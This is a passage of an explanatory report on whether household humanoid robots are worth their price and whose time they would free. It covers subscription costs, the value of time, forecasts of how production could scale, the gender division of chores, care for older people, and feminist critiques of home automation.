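|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | $33 | $22 |
| One | $16 | $11 |
| Two | $8 | $5.50 |
| Three | $5.50 | $3.65 |

The five-year lifespan is a guess, because no household has owned a NEO long enough to wear one out. A family that borrowed the $20,000 at 8 per cent interest over that period would pay about $406 a month, compared with $333 without interest. Electricity adds only around $6 a month, assuming five hours of use a day at NEO's average of about 210 watts and a price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

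Few households have three hours of chores a day for a robot to do. Two average American adults together spend 78 minutes a day on cleaning, laundry and washing up, or 146 minutes including cooking. Epoch AI found that robot demonstrations fell further short of the full task in cooking than in any other chore it assessed. An average person living alone spends only 39 minutes a day on chores other than cooking, so the subscription would cost $25 per hour of chores even if the robot did all of them.

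Any work left to the owner reduces the benefit further. In the earlier laundry example, a robot that failed once per load left its owner with seven of the original 22 minutes of work, so it saved about two-thirds of the time. At that rate, one useful hour a day saves the owner 41 minutes, and the subscription costs $24 per hour saved instead of $16.

According to Epoch AI, robots are two to ten times slower than people on household tasks. An owner can leave a slow robot working and go out, but a robot ten times slower than a person needs 20 hours to do what a person does in two. A customer who hires a robot by the hour pays more if it works slowly. If Tau's robots work at half human speed, a customer paying $30 an hour would spend $60 on work that takes a person one hour.

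### What an hour at home is worth

Economists value an hour of housework in two main ways. Replacement cost is the price of hiring someone else to do it. Opportunity cost is the value of what the person would have done instead, which economists often measure by the person's wage.

For replacement cost, O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* gives a median of $17.07 an hour for American housekeeping cleaners in 2025. For opportunity cost, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a median of $24.51 an hour across all jobs and a mean of $33.54. Wages probably overstate what most people would pay for a free hour. People pay tax on what they earn, many can't choose to work one more hour, and retired people have no wage to use.

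Another approach is to look at what people pay to save time. The U.S. Department of Transportation values an hour of personal travel at half of a typical household's hourly income, or about $14 in 2020, according to WOSU (2020). Median household income was $87,460 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). Dividing that by a 2,080-hour working year and halving it gives about $21 an hour.

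The economist John List and five co-authors worked with the ride-hailing company Lyft to estimate how much people would pay to save time. Their study, *The Value of Time in the United States*, uses random differences in prices and waiting times across more than 14 million observations. People were willing to pay about $19 to save an hour, roughly the median wage after tax. UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money* reports that they valued time 50 per cent more in the rush hour than off-peak and 10 per cent more on weekdays than at weekends.

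About $20 an hour is therefore a reasonable working figure, although waiting for a car is different from scrubbing a bath. Someone who enjoys cooking would pay little to avoid it, while someone who hates cleaning the toilet might pay well over $20 an hour. The time a robot saves by clearing up breakfast is probably also worth more on a working day than on a Sunday.

If the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, NEO's subscription pays for itself when the robot saves 25 hours a month, or 49 minutes a day. If the robot needs supervision at the same rate as in the laundry example, it would have to do 72 minutes of useful work a day to save that much time. That is nearly all of the 78 minutes a day that two average adults together spend on chores other than cooking.

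The official accounts lead to a similar answer. Bridgman values Americans' unpaid housework, excluding cooking, gardening, shopping and care, at about $1.1 trillion in 2024, or around $8,300 for each of 138 million households. A year of NEO costs $5,988, so the robot would have to replace nearly three-quarters of that value to be worth its price. The real share is somewhat higher, because the $8,300 includes appliances and supplies that the household would still have to buy.

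### Against a hired cleaner

A customer pays more for a cleaner than the cleaner earns, because the price also covers things like travel, gaps between jobs and an agency's or platform's share. Cleaning jobs averaged $33 an hour in February 2026, according to Taskrabbit's *How Much Does House Cleaning Cost?* (2026). Angi's *How Much Does Professional House Cleaning Cost?* gives a range of $25 to $80 an hour and an average of about $174 a visit, based on data from more than 90,000 customers. Both companies earn money by connecting customers with cleaners, so their averages may differ from what people pay a cleaner they found through a neighbour.

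The price of NEO's subscription would pay for three and a half hours a week of a human cleaner's time at $33 an hour. The cleaner would need almost no supervision and could already clean the bathroom, but would not be there to clear the table on the other six days.

Epoch AI is more optimistic. It calculates that a household paying $175 for a weekly cleaning visit would recoup the price of a $20,000 robot in about two years. It also expects a large market at that price for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90 per cent reliability. The calculation assumes that the household already pays for a weekly cleaner and could cancel. If the cleaner comes every two weeks, the robot takes 4.4 years to pay for itself, and if the visits are monthly it takes nine and a half years, which may be longer than the robot lasts. The robot would also have to do everything the cleaner did,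 but as of Epoch AI's February 2026 report, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish.

Most families don't have a cleaner they could cancel if they bought a robot. *U.S. Residential Maid Services Industry Is Now Worth $17 Billion*, from a market research blog, estimates that 16 per cent of American households use a cleaning service, up from 8 per cent in 2012, and that a household becomes likely to use one at an income of about $80,000. Most of the other 84 per cent have decided that an hour of cleaning isn't worth $33 to them, or can't afford it. Some may not want a stranger in the house, and it isn't clear that a robot with cameras and a remote operator would suit them better.

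### Machines and services already on sale

Appliances already provide the cheapest time savings. A $500 robot vacuum that lasted five years and saved five minutes a day would cost about $3.30 per hour saved, which NEO could match only on very favourable assumptions. The vacuum also leaves five fewer minutes a day for a humanoid to save, so families with more appliances have less reason to buy one.

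NEO also competes with cheaper general-purpose robots. In July 2026 Weave began taking orders for Isaac 1, designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) gives the price as $7,999, or $449 a month. Spread over five years, the purchase price is $133 a month, so if time is worth $20 an hour, Isaac 1 has to save 13 minutes a day to justify it. Folding takes two average adults about nine minutes a day, so this target is much easier to meet than NEO's. At the subscription price, Isaac 1 would have to save 44 minutes a day, which seems too much for the jobs it does. Renting makes sense mainly as a trial, since the payments exceed the purchase price after 18 months.

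The Nori A3 costs $1,688, or about $28 a month over five years, but its owner has to teach it. Fifty hours of teaching, valued at $20 an hour, would add $1,000 to the cost before the robot did any useful work.

Some services cost far more per hour saved than a robot would. A laundry that collects, washes and folds saves 12 of the 22 minutes that a 10-pound load takes. At an assumed $2 a pound, the customer pays $20 to save those 12 minutes, or $100 an hour. People who pay this may not have a washing machine, or may value a free evening far more than the average person does.

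### What a middle-income household would need

The middle fifth of American households had an average pre-tax income of $78,584 in 2025 and spent $68,983, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). NEO's subscription would take 7.6 per cent of that income. It costs more than the average American household spent on buying vehicles that year ($5,023) and two and a half times what that household spent on furnishings and equipment ($2,355).

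A fuller version of the earlier formula shows what would have to change:

cost per hour saved = (price ÷ months of life + monthly upkeep) ÷ (useful hours − hours of supervision)

The table's base case is a $20,000 robot that lasts five years and costs $100 a month in repairs and power. It does one hour of useful work a day, and its owner spends 20 minutes a day supervising it and correcting its mistakes. Each row changes only the assumptions it lists.

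| Change | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|
| None | $21 |
| Price and upkeep both halve | $11 |
| Two useful hours a day, with 40 minutes of supervision | $11 |
| Lasts ten years | $13 |
| Lasts three years | $32 |
| Supervision falls to 5 minutes a day | $16 |
| Supervision rises to 40 minutes a day | $43 |
| Price and upkeep halve, two useful hours, 10 minutes of supervision | $4 |

At $20 an hour, the starting case roughly breaks even. Doing more hours of work has the same effect as a lower price, so learning to cook could improve a robot's value as much as halving its price. Cutting supervision from 20 minutes to five is worth about as much as $7,000 off the price. The lifespan is harder for a buyer to judge because it depends on both the machine and whether the company stays in business.

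However, breaking even on paper doesn't give a family the money to pay for the robot. The starting case costs $5,200 a year. Moneywise gives the same figure for a cleaner who comes four hours a week at $25 an hour, and calculates that this is more than 8 per cent of a median earner's pay. Most people on that income do their own cleaning. They may well value their time at $20 an hour, but the hours they save don't bring in money unless someone in the household takes on more paid work.

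For a middle-income family, the yearly bill probably matters more than the cost per hour. A $10,000 robot with half the upkeep would cost $2,600 a year, or 3.3 per cent of the middle fifth's income, which is still slightly more than the average household spends on all its furniture and equipment. At $5,000, the bill would be $1,300, and a family might pay it as readily as it pays to replace a refrigerator and a washing machine.

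### One robot for many homes

A household's own robot does little work for its price. If it does one useful hour of work a day, it will work 1,825 hours in five years, while a robot that a company sends from home to home could work 10,000 hours in the same period. At 10,000 hours, Tau's $50,000 machines would cost $5 per hour of work.

Sharing therefore makes the hardware cheap, and the operator becomes the larger cost:

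cost per useful hour = (robot cost per hour + operator's wage ÷ robots per operator) ÷ speed

where speed is a fraction of human speed. With one operator per robot, a cleaner's median wage of $17.07 and half human speed, a useful hour costs $44, more than Taskrabbit's $33. If the software were good enough for one operator to look after four robots, it would cost about $18.50. Neither figure includes moving the robots between homes, insurance, engineers or unsold hours, so a service would need to do better than this to make a profit. A robot can't take the bus to its next customer as a cleaner can.

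Customers who share a robot pay only for the hours they use and avoid repairs and the risk that the machine becomes obsolete. At $60 per useful hour, Tau is cheaper than a NEO subscription for anyone who wants less than about eight useful hours a month. A human cleaner is cheaper than either at that level of use. Shared robots could compete with cleaners sooner than family-owned robots could, because a company can spread each software improvement over thousands of paid hours.

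### How long earlier appliances took

Electric washing machines went on sale in the United States shortly before 1910, and about half of American homes had one by the 1940s. Josephine Cochrane patented a practical dishwasher in 1886, yet dishwashers reached half of American homes only in the late 1990s. The Roomba appeared in 2002, and most homes still have no robot vacuum.

Washing machines could spread only as fast as electricity and running water did. Dishwashers also needed plumbing, as well as kitchen space, and they took over only part of a short chore. Robot vacuums need only a socket but have still spread slowly, which suggests that price and plumbing aren't the only obstacles, and that people don't hurry to buy a machine that saves a few minutes.

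*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a second report for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuums, and that output doubles every three and a half years. If each robot lasts five years, about 115 million are in use, or about one for every 20 of the world's roughly two billion households. If output keeps growing at that rate, half of homes would have one in the late 2030s, about 35 years after the first Roomba.

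Humanoids would spread faster only if they saved a lot of time and factories could make enough of them. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000, doubling every six months. They distrust that trend because it starts from so few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. If a leap in ability caused a rush of orders at the end of 2027, they think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly feasible by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

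That would not be enough for half of American homes, or 69 million. If robots last five years, replacing the ones that wear out in those homes would take about 14 million new robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that more than 15 million a year by 2030 would require unusually favorable conditions, and factories and warehouses would compete with families for the same machines. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output would cover about 500,000 humanoids a year.

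### Will prices fall far enough?

Market forecasts offer little help in judging when a home robot would be worth its price, because they disagree so widely. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) notes that the investment bank Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the 2035 humanoid market sixfold from $6 billion. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots* (2026) forecasts up to $750 billion for the same year, about 20 times Goldman's new estimate. The forecasters also benefit from excitement about robots, though this doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Roland Berger is a consultancy that presents humanoids as an opportunity for industrial companies, and the investment bank William Blair discloses in Sparenblek's *Race to Infinite Labor* (2026) that it does business, and seeks to do more, with companies it covers.

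The forecast hourly costs also don't apply to homes. Roland Berger projects operating costs of $2 an hour. William Blair's *The Sub-10 Dollar Hourly Wage* forecasts that the cost of a humanoid will fall from about $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000 as production grows, with operating costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. A $25,000 robot has to work for 12,500 hours, or nearly seven hours every day for five years, to bring the purchase price alone down to $2 an hour. A factory can provide that much work, but a family with one useful hour a day would pay about $14 an hour for the same robot over the same period. *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), from RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to transform the economy, is right that the cost per hour of work matters more than the purchase price, but in a home that cost depends mostly on how much work there is.

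Humanoid prices appear to be falling. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News. Some of that drop probably came from selling smaller models such as the G1, so it overstates how much cheaper any one robot became. The market research firm IDTechEx expects the industry average to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, or about 17 per cent a year, according to Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*.

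Four-legged robots are a useful precedent for how far prices might fall. Denain and Rivière, who don't sell robots, found that Chinese makers had undercut Boston Dynamics, the established American company, by more than 90 per cent, with basic models at about $1,600. Humanoid prices may not fall as far, because humanoids need hands and four-legged robots don't. William Blair attributes over half the cost of building a humanoid to its actuators and joints, and well over half of NEO's joints are in its hands.

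Falling prices are also a reason to wait. If the price of a new robot falls 20 per cent in a year, from $20,000 to $16,000, a year-old robot with four of its five years left is worth about $12,800. Its first year has cost the owner $7,200, instead of $4,000 at stable prices. In the starting case above, that raises the cost of an hour saved from $21 to about $35, so a family that can manage its own laundry for a few more years would do better to wait.

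Rodney Brooks allows for at most a fourfold fall in price. If NEO's price and upkeep both fell that much, and the robot still saved 40 minutes a day, each hour saved would cost about $5, far below any of the estimates of what people's time is worth. If it saved only ten minutes a day, the cost would be back at $21 an hour.

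## How much time would home robots free, and whose?

A home robot's value to a family depends largely on how much time it saves, and nobody has yet measured this saving in homes with a general-purpose robot. The available estimates come only from expert forecasts, calculations based on time diaries, and studies of people who got help with chores in other ways.

### What experts expected

Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked 65 AI experts how much of the time people spend on 17 domestic tasks could be automated within five and ten years. According to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, 29 of the experts were in Britain and 36 in Japan. They answered between September 2020 and June 2021. Each expert first gave estimates alone, then saw a summary of everyone's answers, including the reasons for the highest and lowest, and could revise, which all but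 eight did. "Automation" meant any use of AI, so the estimates cover software that orders groceries as well as robots that unpack them.

| Share of time that AI could take over (average estimate) | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Washing dishes | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
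| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| **Average of all 17 tasks** | **27%** | **39%** |

On average, experts estimated that automation could save 44 per cent of the time spent on housework and 28 per cent of the time spent on care within ten years. These averages weight every task equally, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking. For the chores a home robot would do (cooking, cleaning, laundry and washing up), the experts' estimates imply that the average American would save about 33 of the 73 minutes spent on them each day.

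The experts' estimates of the share of time that machines would save in ten years ranged from 9 to 72 per cent. People in corporate research and start-ups, who are closest to building such products, expected less (35 per cent) than academics (40 per cent) or people on the business side (42 per cent). British experts' estimates averaged 42 per cent and Japanese experts' 36 per cent.

British men were more optimistic than British women, at 46 per cent against 38, while in Japan men were slightly less optimistic than women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert jobs have hardly done any housework, and so see little demand for automating it. Lulu Shi, one of the researchers, adds in *The Future of Housework* (Shi and Oda, 2025) that Japanese experts of both sexes expected the technology to be expensive, but the women more often thought it would be worth the money.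 These explanations are tentative, because there were few experts and the researchers did not choose them at random.

The five-year forecasts had target dates between late 2025 and mid-2026, and they were too high for most physical chores. No robot that a family could buy by then folded clothes or washed dishes without human help. Cleaning came closest to its forecast because of robot vacuums, though floors are only part of cleaning.

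The ten-year forecasts, due in 2030 and 2031, look more reasonable. Figure, the humanoid maker, reports that its robot completed 56 per cent of whole tasks in 30 unseen homes, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). Figure ran the test itself, but it counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure, a stricter rule than most company tests use.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. Newer panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, ask about AI's effect on society as a whole, not on individual chores. The closest equivalent is a question on Metaculus (2024), a website that pools predictions, where users gave a 45 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030.

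### A much higher estimate

Several of the same researchers produced a far larger figure by another route. Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023), in *The future of unpaid work*, estimated that automation could save 50 to 60 per cent of all unpaid work in Britain and Japan. They matched 19 domestic tasks with paid jobs and borrowed published scores for how easily machines could take over those jobs. Cooking got the score of cooks and bakers, for example, and shopping got the score of cleaners and maids. They then applied each score to the time people record in diaries:

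time after automation = time before × (1 − score)

On an average weekday, a Japanese woman aged 20 to 59 would save up to 3.5 hours and a British woman about 3. A British man would save an hour and a half, and a Japanese man about an hour.

The borrowed scores are a weak basis for estimating time saved. Two of the three sets give the chance that machines will take over a whole occupation, not the share of its hours that they would save. A 66 per cent chance that robots will replace cleaners entirely doesn't mean that a family will spend 66 per cent less time cleaning. Hertog and colleagues argue that the two measures converge when averaged over many tasks. The three sets also differ sharply on single tasks, with scores of 80, 46 and 62 per cent for cooking and 8, 0.3 and 56 per cent for physical childcare. The totals are close largely because such differences cancel out.

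Businesses can also automate more easily than homes can. A hotel laundry, for example, washes thousands of identical sheets, while a family washes a few of everything. Hertog and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their results as an upper limit.

### An estimate for one family

The Bureau of Labor Statistics diaries for 2025 suggest what a robot would have to do to save a couple a lot of time. Where both partners have jobs and live with at least one child under 18, the average woman spends 98 minutes a day on cleaning, laundry, cooking and washing up, and the average man spends 50. A couple with these averages would spend 148 minutes a day, about 71 of them on cooking if they divide kitchen time between cooking and washing up as other men and women do.

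time freed = minutes the robot takes over − minutes spent minding it − rebound

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cleaning, laundry and washing up taken over (of 77 minutes) | Half | 80% | 95% |
| Share of cooking taken over (of 71 minutes) | None | A quarter | Three-quarters |
| Minutes taken over | 38 | 79 | 126 |
| Minutes spent minding the robot | 19 (half) | 26 (a third) | 13 (a tenth) |
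| Rebound | 5 (a quarter of the rest) | 11 (a fifth) | 11 (a tenth) |
| **Minutes freed per day** | **14** | **42** | **102** |
| **Hours freed per week** | **1.7** | **4.9** | **11.9** |

In the low case, the robot does some of the cleaning and tidying and often gets stuck. In the middle case, it needs about as much minding as the laundry robot that fails once per load. In the high case, it cooks most meals and finishes nearly everything without help. Rebound offsets a smaller share of the time saved as we move from the low case to the high case, because a more independent robot does more of the extra work itself.

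Robots on sale in late 2026 would probably reach the low case at best. The middle case would require a robot that fails in only about one action in 50 and can chop vegetables and watch a pan. Even then, the family would save slightly less than the 49 minutes a day needed to cover the price of NEO's subscription, if their time is worth $20 an hour.

Two assumptions matter most. If the robot in the middle case took over three-quarters of the cooking instead of a quarter, the family would save another 19 minutes a day. If it needed minding for a tenth of the time instead of a third, they would save another 15.

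The couple spend about six hours a day between them on household activities, shopping and child care. The robot would free 4 per cent of that time in the low case, 12 per cent in the middle case and 28 per cent in the high case, all well below the 50 to 60 per cent of unpaid work. The gap arises mainly because Hertog and colleagues also count shopping, repairs, household management and some care, which a home robot would help little with.

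### Care that people want from people

In families with small children, childcare takes more time than the chores a robot might do. Employed women who live with a child under six spend about 91 minutes a day on housework and kitchen work and 122 minutes looking after the children.

Housework and childcare also overlap. Women who live with a child under 13 do about an hour and a half of household activities a day with a child in their care. If a robot emptied the dishwasher during that time, the mother would have her hands free, but she would still have to listen for the child and could not go out. She would therefore still be minding a child for some of the 42 minutes freed in the middle case.

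Many people also don't want machines to do this work. Lehdonvirta and colleagues told their experts to judge only technical feasibility, but when the experts explained why care would be hard to automate, most wrote about other things, such as privacy, the child's development and whether parents would accept it. One called childcare "the very last thing society will ever accept as suitable for automated services".

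Shi found a similar pattern in a survey of the British public, in which people imagined owning technology that could do each of the 17 tasks. Those living with a partner were quite willing to use it for housework but much less willing to use it for care. Teaching a child was the exception, perhaps because a tutor on a screen is easier to picture than a robot that bathes a toddler. The product was imaginary, so the answers are better evidence of which tasks people would hand over first than of how many people would buy it.

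### Planning and noticing

Someone has to notice that the children's shoes are too small before anyone can buy new ones. The sociologist Allison Daminger calls this kind of work cognitive labour. In a 2019 study based on interviews with 35 American couples, Daminger divided it into four steps: anticipating a need, finding options, deciding between them, and monitoring the results. Women did more of it overall, including most of the anticipating and monitoring, while couples made the decisions more or less together.

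Time diaries largely miss the work of organising and planning for a household. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, American women spend 11 minutes a day on it, and men spend five. But the diaries record only one main activity at a time, so they leave out the planning people often do while driving or trying to fall asleep, such as remembering a dentist's appointment.

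A robot with cameras could take over some of the noticing, such as seeing that the bin is full or the detergent is running out. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a future helper that would interpret what the household wants, put the jobs in order, check the results and remember each person's preferences, with a remote expert approving the exceptions. Daminger notes that tools like ChatGPT have raised similar hopes for household planning, and expects advertisers to promise rescue from "calendar management hell" as they once did from washing day.

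Such tools may well help people find options and keep lists, but they can't settle how clean the house should be, whose turn it is to host the grandparents, or whether a quiet child is tired or unhappy. A robot also creates more planning, because someone has to decide what it does today, keep it out of the baby's room at nap time, and check that it didn't put the wool jumper in the dryer.

### Who gets the time

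Women do most of the chores that a robot would take over, so they should save the most time. "Women will get more free time," Ekaterina Hertog told Euronews (2023). In the middle estimate for one family, the mother gains 29 of the 42 minutes saved each day and the father gains 13, if each minds the robot in proportion to the chores it takes from them. The gap between their daily chores falls from 48 minutes to 32, but she still does nearly twice as much as he does.

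That result depends on who looks after the robot.

| Middle case, minutes of chores left per day, including minding and rebound | Mother | Father | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 98 | 50 | 48 |
| Both mind the robot, in proportion | 69 | 37 | 32 |
| Only the mother minds it | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Only the father minds it | 54 | 52 | 2 |

If the mother does all the supervising of the robot, it saves each parent almost the same amount of time and hardly narrows the gap between them. If the father does it all, the gap nearly disappears, but he saves no time.

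Research on robot vacuums suggests that the mother usually ends up with the job. The researcher Yumiko Oda interviewed 30 married women in Japan about living with a Roomba and found that they treated it in one of three ways.

Mothers with full-time jobs tended to treat the cleaning robot as a servant. They ran it from their phones while they were out, taped down the carpets so that it would not get stuck, and went on doing the rest of the housework themselves. Mothers at home often treated it as a child, watching over it and feeling sorry for it when it got caught on something. They weren't trying to save time, and one had bought it to clean under the sofa because her baby licked things off the floor. The division of chores between husband and wife did not change in either group.

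The remaining women treated the robot as a friend, and their families did join in. Children tidied their toys away so that the Roomba wouldn't suck them up. But the novelty often wore off. One woman said that her husband now complained about the noise and that the children, who used to fight over pressing the button, had lost interest.

Thirty interviews are too few to show how common each pattern is, and the findings may not apply outside Japan, where wives do about five times as much housework as their husbands, a far higher ratio than in the United States or Britain. A humanoid would also do much more than a robot vacuum. But the vacuums did not make husbands responsible for cleaning, and there is no obvious reason why a more capable machine would.

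Men might also do less than before. A father who loads the dishwasher every evening could treat the robot as doing his share, while the mother's remaining work, such as bathing the children and planning the week, stays the same. His chores fall in each of the table's first three rows, but he would not necessarily spend the time saved on the tasks that remain. Shi found that among people living with a partner, men were more willing than women to use technology to teach their child, but found no such difference among single people. This suggests that the division of work in couples shapes what each partner wants to hand over.

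### What people do with freed time

The most careful experiment on relief from housework, *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022), took place in Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi. The participants were mothers who worked for pay at least 25 hours a week. On average, they did about 40 hours of paid work and 41 hours of unpaid work a week. Washing one load at a local laundry cost more than three times a day's wage, so few of them ever paid for it.

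Whillans and West randomly assigned the women to three groups. For three weeks, 349 women received weekly vouchers worth 500 Kenyan shillings (about $5) for cooked meals or laundry, 366 received the same amount in cash, and 355 received neither. Based on pilot work, the researchers expected the vouchers to save three to seven hours a week, about the same as the middle case for the American family.

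The vouchers reduced women's reported burden of unpaid work more than cash did. On a scale from −3 (a lot less) to +3 (a lot more), women with vouchers rated the change at −2.3 on average, and women with cash at −0.7. But a week after the help ended, the groups did not differ in well-being, stress, or conflict with partners or closest relatives. Whillans and West had predicted that vouchers would do better than cash, and that both would do better than nothing. Depending on the outcome, the data were between 36 and 70 times more likely if the groups did not differ.

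All three groups improved, including the one that got no help. One likely reason is that every woman was paid for answering the surveys, which raised incomes in the comparison group by 14 per cent and left the experiment without a group that received nothing. The help was brief, and the women had to walk to collect their meals and washing. The pandemic ended recruitment early, at 1,070 women instead of a possible 2,000.

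Some women may have used the time to earn more. Among the 30 per cent who owned a small business, those with vouchers earned 343 shillings more than those with cash and 309 more than the comparison group. But cash reduced these women's stress more than vouchers did. Both results are exploratory, so a new trial would have to confirm them. Across all the women, extra hours of paid work or socialising did not explain the benefits of the vouchers.

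An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Sixty working adults in Vancouver spent 40 Canadian dollars on a time-saving purchase one weekend and the same amount on a material purchase another. They were in a better mood and less stressed after saving time. But they were much richer than the women in Kibera, and the experiment compared saving time with buying things, not with having the cash. Neither experiment tested help that lasts for years, as a robot's would. Still, the Kibera result is evidence against one argument for public subsidies, that freeing people from chores is worth more to them than the same amount of money.

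It is just as uncertain whether freed time leads women into paid work. *Silicon caregivers* (Hertog, Ruppanner and Churchill, 2024) cites studies finding that women with higher earnings spend more on paid household help, while men's earnings make no difference. That is mostly evidence that earning more lets women buy help, rather than that help leads them into paid work. Belgium's subsidies for domestic help provide a better test, and there the effect on women's employment depended on their skills.

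Hertog and colleagues (2023) calculated an upper limit on how many women without jobs could take one if some of their unpaid work were automated. They counted a woman as a possible full-time worker if automation left her more than eight free hours between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and as a possible part-time worker if it left her more than four. By that test, up to 9.3 per cent of working-age women in Japan and 5.8 per cent in Britain could take a job, if all of them wanted one and found one. Most could work only part time. In Britain only about 0.5 per cent could work full time, because women there do most of their unpaid work between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and automating part of it would leave few of them with eight hours free in a row.

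A saving of 42 minutes a day usually comes in pieces, such as ten minutes after breakfast and half an hour in the evening, which seriously limits what robots could do for employment. It might let someone who already works part time add an hour or two a week, but it would seldom make a new job possible. Rest is the easiest use for such short periods, and households in the Japanese robot vacuum trial spent some of theirs resting.

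### Families that can't afford one

Poorer households spend more time on domestic work than richer ones, so a robot could free more of their time, but they are less able to buy one. A quarter of Americans in full-time jobs earn $840 a week or less, and NEO's subscription would take at least 14 per cent of their pay before tax. These workers average 4.2 hours of leisure a day, hardly more than the 4.05 hours of people who earn between $1,321 and $2,020 a week.

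If only well-off families had robots, those families would gain about 250 hours a year in the middle case, or more than six 40-hour weeks. Hertog and colleagues warn that parents could invest that time in their careers, health and children, and so widen the gap between rich and poor. They also mention that the pattern could reverse for interactive care, because more educated parents may be warier of handing it to machines. Their children might then get more human attention, while poorer children get more automated care.

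Renting by the hour makes home robots more affordable. At the €26 an hour that Min reports for a humanoid cleaner, one visit a week costs about a quarter as much as NEO's subscription. In Shi's survey, price was the most consistent influence on whether people wanted the technology, and for single people it was the only resource tested that mattered. Lower prices would therefore probably spread the benefits more widely than better robots would.

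Neither option is realistic for most of the world's women. NEO's monthly fee is about nine months' earnings for the typical woman in the Kibera trial. Where families still carry water and firewood, the taps and clean stoves that Loureiro and Ajayi reviewed would save far more time for the same money.

### Old and disabled people living alone

Hours freed are a poor measure of a robot's value to someone who can't do the chores. Americans aged 75 and over have 7.4 hours of leisure a day, the most of any age group, so many of them lack strength or balance rather than time. A robot that took three hours to wash the dishes and change the bed would save such a person no time, but the chores would get done, and help with a few jobs like these can determine whether someone can keep living at home.

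Unlike a weekly cleaner, a robot would be there every day to pick a dropped towel off the floor before someone trips on it. A wheelchair user who drops a phone could have it back in a minute instead of waiting for an assistant's next visit. Human help is not always available either, since one in four older people worldwide has unmet needs for long-term care, according to a meta-analysis that Hertog, Ruppanner and Churchill cite.

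Reliability matters more to frail owners than to any other group. If a laundry robot catches a sleeve in the dryer door, a healthy owner spends five minutes freeing it, but an owner who can't bend down has to wait for a visitor. A remote operator could solve many of these problems, but the owner would then have a stranger looking through cameras in the bedroom and bathroom. A falling humanoid is also most dangerous to someone with brittle bones who can't step out of the way, so a stable robot on wheels would suit many of these homes better.

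Help with physical care, such as washing, dressing and getting out of bed, is much further off. The experts consulted by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought that AI could take over 35 per cent of the time spent caring for adults within ten years, and the researchers concluded that technology may offer no quick answer to caring for ageing populations at home. In their written answers, some experts mentioned what children might think of being cared for by machines, but none seems to have mentioned what old people might think.

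Hertog, Ruppanner and Churchill analysed how 13,839 people aged 20 to 59 in 28 European countries answered a 2017 survey question about how comfortable they would feel if a robot looked after them when they were old or infirm. Men, people with more education and people in professional or managerial jobs were more comfortable with the idea. So were people in places where more women had jobs and the state spent less on old age, perhaps because they expected less help from relatives or public services.

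Women were less comfortable with such a robot than men, although they are the most likely to need one, because they usually outlive men and so more often end up living alone. The analysis included only people of working age, so most of them were imagining a distant future. Robotics research has a similar gap. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of people directing several home robots in ordinary speech, names old and disabled people as a group that could benefit but does not study what they need.

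### Feminist arguments for and against

In *Women, Race and Class* (1981), the philosopher Angela Davis argued that housework as a private, unpaid duty of women was becoming obsolete because industry could do it better. She envisioned trained, well-paid teams going from home to home with advanced cleaning machines, quickly finishing what a housewife does slowly by hand. She believed private companies would not offer this at a price working-class families could afford, so the public would have to pay for it. She also opposed paying housewives a wage, partly because Black women in the United States had been paid for housework as servants for generations without becoming any freer.

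Tau's cleaning visits resemble this plan more than NEO does, because one machine serves many homes and a worker operates it. Unlike a public service, though, Tau is a private company that wants its customers' recordings. A robot that each family buys for itself goes against Davis's plan, because it keeps housework private and leaves each household to manage its own machine.

Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek pursue that objection in *After Work* (2023). They don't oppose labour-saving technology, but they argue that a century of it freed little time because each family went on doing its own cooking and washing at home, to standards that kept rising. They would prefer shared kitchens, laundries and child care, and want people to have more say over how they spend their time. American data on hours of housework support their account of the past, but are a weaker guide to the effects of robots that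 can work alone.

Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy focus more on who designs and controls the machines. According to Hertog, Ruppanner and Churchill's summary, their book *The Smart Wife* (2020) argues that mostly male engineers are building devices modelled on the 1950s housewife. Companies often market these devices to men as a replacement for a wife's labour. This marketing treats her work as routine and overlooks the parts that nobody sees. The devices also create "digital housekeeping", which means installing, connecting and updating them. Men tend to take this on as a hobby, though it can later fall to women.

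Small studies of smart homes support some of this. UTS's *Who really benefits from smart tech at home* (2025) describes interviews with 12 families. In one, the father had made the house so elaborate that his children struggled to turn the lights on and off. Aagaard (2022) found that digital housekeeping can include more of the family but also risks reinforcing existing roles. Another qualitative study, however, found that women were enthusiastic early buyers of smart cooking devices.

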